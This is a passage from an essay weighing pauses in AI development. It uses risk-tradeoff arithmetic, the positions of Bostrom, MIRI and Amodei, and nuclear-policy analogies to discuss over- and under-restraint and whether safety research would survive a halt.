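| Value of never building AI (*s*) | Pause cuts risk from 10% to 5% | Pause cuts risk from 10% to 9% | Pause cuts risk from 50% to 25% |
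|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 2% | Any |
| 0.8 | 33% | 9% | Any |

"Any" means that never building AI would be at least as good as building it at a 50% risk, so even a pause that might last forever would be worth trying.

Mowshowitz's remarks imply a fairly high *s*. He wrote that he would choose building AI over never building it only if the risk were below some level, which he put above 2% but far below 50%. At that level the two options are equally good to him, so his *s* must be well above 0.5. MIRI's leaders thought that never building AI would mean losing nearly all of the future's value, so they would put *s* close to 0.

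Bostrom's paper also implies an *s* close to 0, for a different reason. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that they could expect to live about 1,400 years if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Never building it would then be worth 40/1,400, or about 0.03. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97%.

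MIRI and Bostrom nearly agree on how bad a permanent halt would be, so their disagreement about restraint must come from their other estimates. MIRI's researchers would accept a considerable chance that a halt becomes permanent in return for a safer launch, because they think the risk of going ahead soon is very high.

The illustration treats waiting as harmless, but Bostrom's assumptions imply that about one person in 40 dies each year. Under his formula, a pause that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would be worthwhile only if it lasted about two years and three months or less, even with no chance of becoming permanent. For a two-year pause, the highest acceptable chance of it becoming permanent would be about 0.6%, not 5%.

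Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, strongly objects to this way of counting. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that it leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He thinks hardly anyone would accept a substantial chance of everyone dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges part of this in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he writes that he set aside the effect on humanity's long-term survival and that other factors matter too.

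Counting future generations makes a short delay in AI development seem like a very small loss, because a few years matter little in a future that may last for millions. But it also makes a permanent halt a much greater loss, if the best futures depend on superintelligence. People who care most about the distant future therefore have reason to accept a longer pause and to worry more about whether it will end.

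The amount of safety a pause adds matters just as much. If a pause cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, a 2% chance that it became permanent could make it a mistake. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against the other dangers that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

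Nobody has a good way to estimate *q*. The reactor halt helps little, because it was never worldwide and is now ending in several countries. It is better evidence that a halt can last decades than that one can last forever. On Bostrom's assumptions, a 40-year halt followed by a launch at 5% risk would be worth about 0.37 to people alive today, much less than launching now but far more than never launching.

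### Narrow limits and diffuse costs

Restraint that forbids one clearly defined activity is less likely to go too far than restraint that makes everything slower and more expensive. The test ban, for example, restrained too little, because it left the weapons laboratories free to test underground.

The latest two reactors at Vogtle, an American plant, took 14 years to build, though nobody decided that American reactors should take that long. Reason, a libertarian magazine, puts most of the blame on regulation and gives averages of about five years in Japan and nearly seven in France. But the causes were mixed, and the problem has been hard to fix partly because there was no single rule to repeal and no date by which anyone had to decide whether to continue.

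Current proposals for AI contain both kinds of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He suggests that a law should instead have five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's
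- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- a slower pace for the most advanced AI in general

The speed limit looks most like the test ban, because it singles out one dangerous activity and leaves the rest of the industry free to work. It also addresses the question that *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes as the biggest in the debate. That piece introduces an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

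But a speed limit would be much harder to define than a ban on open-air tests. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. The difference between a useful tool and a system that improves itself is therefore partly one of degree. A breach would also be hard to detect from outside, so the limit would depend heavily on evaluators inside the companies. If they missed a breach, or if the law defined self-improvement too narrowly, the limit would restrain too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, already considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

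The rest of Amodei's package could add costs the way reactor regulation did. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both ideas, and there are good arguments for them, since a weak federal law could otherwise prevent stronger protection. But separate federal and state reviews helped delay American reactors.

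AI companies should find new rules easier to absorb than reactor builders did, because training a model takes months, whereas a utility could have spent billions on a reactor over ten years before a rule changed. A company that had to repeat some of the work would lose time and money, but it would probably not have to abandon a decade's investment. Data centres take longer to build, so they are more exposed to rule changes.

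Other restrictions might slow AI without anybody intending it. Bostrom mentions taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Governments may have good reasons for each, but he argues that they should also consider whether they want slower AI progress. He also worries about "safety theater", in which companies spend their effort on paperwork that doesn't address the real dangers.

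Too much restraint in some areas can therefore occur alongside too little in others. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, predicts in a comment quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that society will take dramatic steps that achieve little and fail to take simple ones that would help a lot more. For example, a country could make medical AI slow and expensive to introduce while its leading companies rushed to develop self-improving systems.

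An expiry date would make a limit less likely to persist by default. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest computing centres were idle. SALT I also had a time limit. But a limit can still outlast its expiry date, as the nuclear test moratorium did by 20 months.

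### Whether safety work would survive a halt

A halt is much less useful if safety researchers have nothing to study. Amodei thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares testing their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight and believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with one or two extra years to study them. Amodei has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells these models and a coordinated slowdown would let the leading developers keep their positions, but this doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

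Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. Progress is moderate before superintelligence is ready, because researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once they have the real system, he expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then slows because the easiest problems have been solved. In most of his scenarios, the best pause comes late and lasts from a few months to a few years.

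A serious weakness of this plan is that developers would have to race towards superintelligence and then stop when it was almost within reach, when the commercial and military rewards for continuing were greatest. Bostrom acknowledges that a competitive environment leaves less room for such a pause, and that whoever is ahead now leads by only a few months. The lengths of his phases are also assumptions. If the windfall turned out to be small, people would have hurried to the most dangerous point for little benefit.

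Nuclear power shows that safety work can continue during a long halt in construction. The American industry lost much of its skill at building reactors, but INPO kept inspecting the ones already running.

A halt that applied only to training more powerful models might work in a similar way. Companies would still earn money from their existing models, and researchers could keep studying those models, though they would learn less about the dangers of systems that did not yet exist. The wider ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would do more damage to safety research. It would also prohibit the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms, which would remove much of what safety researchers now use. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably accept that loss, because they don't expect current methods to make superintelligence safe in time.

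Governments can also lose safety expertise without any halt. In early 2025, when the American government was trying to speed up AI, it reportedly planned to dismiss 500 employees of the agency that housed the AI Safety Institute. An article in Just Security warned that this would gut the government's knowledge of AI. A failed campaign for a pause could do harm too. Bostrom suggests that if no catastrophe followed, people would stop listening to those who had warned of one, and companies might sideline their own safety researchers.

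A government that wanted a pause could pay to preserve this expertise, as the United States paid to maintain its weapons laboratories after the test ban. It would need to keep safety researchers employed and give them enough computing power and the most advanced existing models to study.
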